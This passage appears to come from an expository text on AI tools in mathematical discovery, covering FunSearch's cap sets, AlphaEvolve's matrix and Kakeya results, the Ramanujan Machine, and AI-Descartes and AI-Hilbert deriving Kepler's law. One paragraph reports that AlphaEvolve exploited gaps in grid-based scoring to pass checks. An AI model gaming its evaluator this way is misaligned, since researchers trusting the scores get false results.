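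Blind search would probably have failed. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 nonconstant coefficients, all of which must vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map's three polynomials together have only 360.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether a person could have found the map. Its last output factors as F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which is impossible for a map with a polynomial inverse. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts with a similar output, x + x²y + x³z, and assumes that the other two contain z only to the first power. He then makes the simplest choice at each step until the determinant is constant. The result is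 Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates. The derivation needs only elementary algebra, but van den Essen based its starting point on the known map.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation of the map. Four days after the announcement, Speyer posted that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Gao generalizes this idea to produce new kinds of counterexamples in higher dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

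### Searching for programs that build examples

A cap set is a collection of strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2, of the same length, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For length two, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would spoil it, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each length, but know its size only up to length six.

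Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, to the problem. A language model writes a short function that gives every string a priority. A fixed program then goes through the strings from highest to lowest priority and adds each one to a set unless it breaks the rule. The size of the set is the function's score, and high-scoring functions go into later prompts for the model to improve. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 strings of length eight, compared with the previous record of 496.

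The 512 strings form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one string would complete a forbidden trio. To check the set, a computer only has to confirm that none of these strings is in it. This proves that a valid set of 512 strings exists, but it doesn't show whether one of 513 does. Searching for examples can raise the lower bound on the largest possible size, but proving an upper bound takes a different kind of argument.

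Because FunSearch returns a program, people can also learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code for the 512 strings by hand into an explicit construction. In a related search, they noticed that the best program treated certain groups of positions alike, and they used this symmetry to improve a bound for very long strings beyond the program's result.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. In tests on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, it matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. One of its methods multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. One can check the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the 16 entries of the product.

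Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution for most of them and improved several. One asks for small Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The space consists of triples (x, y, z) of numbers modulo a prime p, so it has p³ points. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. Most of the set consists of the points for which

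y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares modulo p, with g = (p − 1)/4. About half of the numbers modulo p are squares, so roughly a quarter of the points qualify.

A short argument shows that this works for every such prime. A line in direction (1, a, b) consists of the points (t, y₀ + at, z₀ + bt). Along it, the two expressions become t² + (a + b)t + c and t² + (a − b)t + d, and we can give c and d any values by choosing y₀ and z₀. We choose them so that the expressions equal (t + (a + b)/2)² and (t + (a − b)/2)². Both are squares for every t, so the set contains the whole line. Two small additions in the plane x = 0 handle the remaining directions.

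Georgiev and colleagues used Deep Think, another Google system, to derive formulas for the sizes of such sets, and compared the results with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The corresponding proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand.

A program search can exploit gaps in the scoring. If a function is supposed to be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only on a grid, the search may find one that is negative between the grid points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps. They also found that expert advice in the prompt nearly always improved the results. On a related problem, just telling AlphaEvolve that a smaller set was possible led it to find one. They consider the system best suited to problems that need the right combination of standard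 ideas rather than a new idea.

### Formulas guessed from numbers

The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel presented in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. It is not a neural network. It calculates many candidate formulas to high precision and reports those whose digits match a constant. One of its finds is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

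Stopping after each level gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857, 3.7845 and 3.7844, which approach the true value, 3.78442…. Matching digits are strong evidence but not a proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places without being one. When the Technion group published its work, several of the conjectures had been easy to prove, while others were still unproved.

Networks can also guess recurrences, rules that produce each term of a sequence from earlier ones. In 2022 Stéphane d'Ascoli, Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny and colleagues trained a transformer to do this on made-up sequences. Its guesses can be tested on further terms, but passing these tests doesn't prove that a rule holds for the whole sequence.

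A finite check can be enough to prove a formula for a sequence that has a definition. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, ..., each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. From every third number (2, 8, 34, 144), a program might produce the rule that each term is four times the previous one plus the one before that. The rule holds throughout the Fibonacci sequence if Fₙ₊₆ − 4Fₙ₊₃ − Fₙ is always zero. This expression also follows the Fibonacci rule, so if it is zero for two consecutive values of n, it is zero for all later ones. It is 13 − 12 − 1 = 0 at n = 1 and 21 − 20 − 1 = 0 at n = 2, which completes the proof.

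Harder conjectures about sequences can go to proof-writing models, like those tested in *OEIS Open*.

### Deriving a law from axioms

A physical law may follow from more basic laws, although it has no definition to prove it from. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) combine symbolic regression with logical reasoning in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*. Their system, AI-Descartes, fits formulas to data, then uses an automated reasoning program to compare them with what a set of axioms implies. They tested it on Kepler's third law, Einstein's law for how moving clocks slow down, and Langmuir's law for how gas sticks to a surface. A few data points could be enough, because the theory helped choose among formulas with similar errors.

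For two stars a distance d apart, symbolic regression found the formula √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) for the orbital period. This formula cannot be derived from theory, in which the masses m₁ and m₂ have equal weight, but it differs from the derivable law by less than 0.17% for all masses and distances, including those outside the data. Measuring the error on the data alone could not guarantee this.

*Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* describes a method that searches for the law and its proof together. It requires the axioms and the law to be polynomials, and the proof is a certificate that writes the law in terms of the axioms. A certificate for Kepler's law shows how this works. Suppose two stars circle their common center of mass at distances d₁ and d₂ from it, turning at a rate ω. Three axioms, written as expressions that must equal zero,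 are

For two stars in circular orbits around their center of mass, three expressions equal zero: A = m₁d₁ − m₂d₂, because the stars balance about the center of mass; B = d₁ + d₂ − d, because their distances from the center of mass add up to the distance between them; and C = d₁d²ω² − Gm₂, because gravity keeps the first star in its circular orbit.

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

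m₂(d³ω² − G(m₁ + m₂)) = (m₁ + m₂)C − d²ω²(A + m₂B).

If A, B and C are all zero, the left-hand side is also zero. Since m₂ is not zero, d³ω² = G(m₁ + m₂). The period is T = 2π/ω, so T² = 4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)), which is Kepler's third law with both masses included.

AI-Hilbert can use data to make up for gaps in the axioms, and it recovered Kepler's law and a formula for the power that orbiting bodies lose as gravitational waves. The method cannot handle laws that contain sines or exponentials unless they can be rewritten as polynomials. Physicists already knew all the laws that the two programs recovered, and suitable axioms were available for them. On a new problem, choosing the axioms may be the hardest part.

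A law with a certificate is also only as reliable as the axioms it was derived from. Kepler's law follows from Newton's theory of gravity, but Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the orbit, and no derivation from Newton's axioms could have revealed it.
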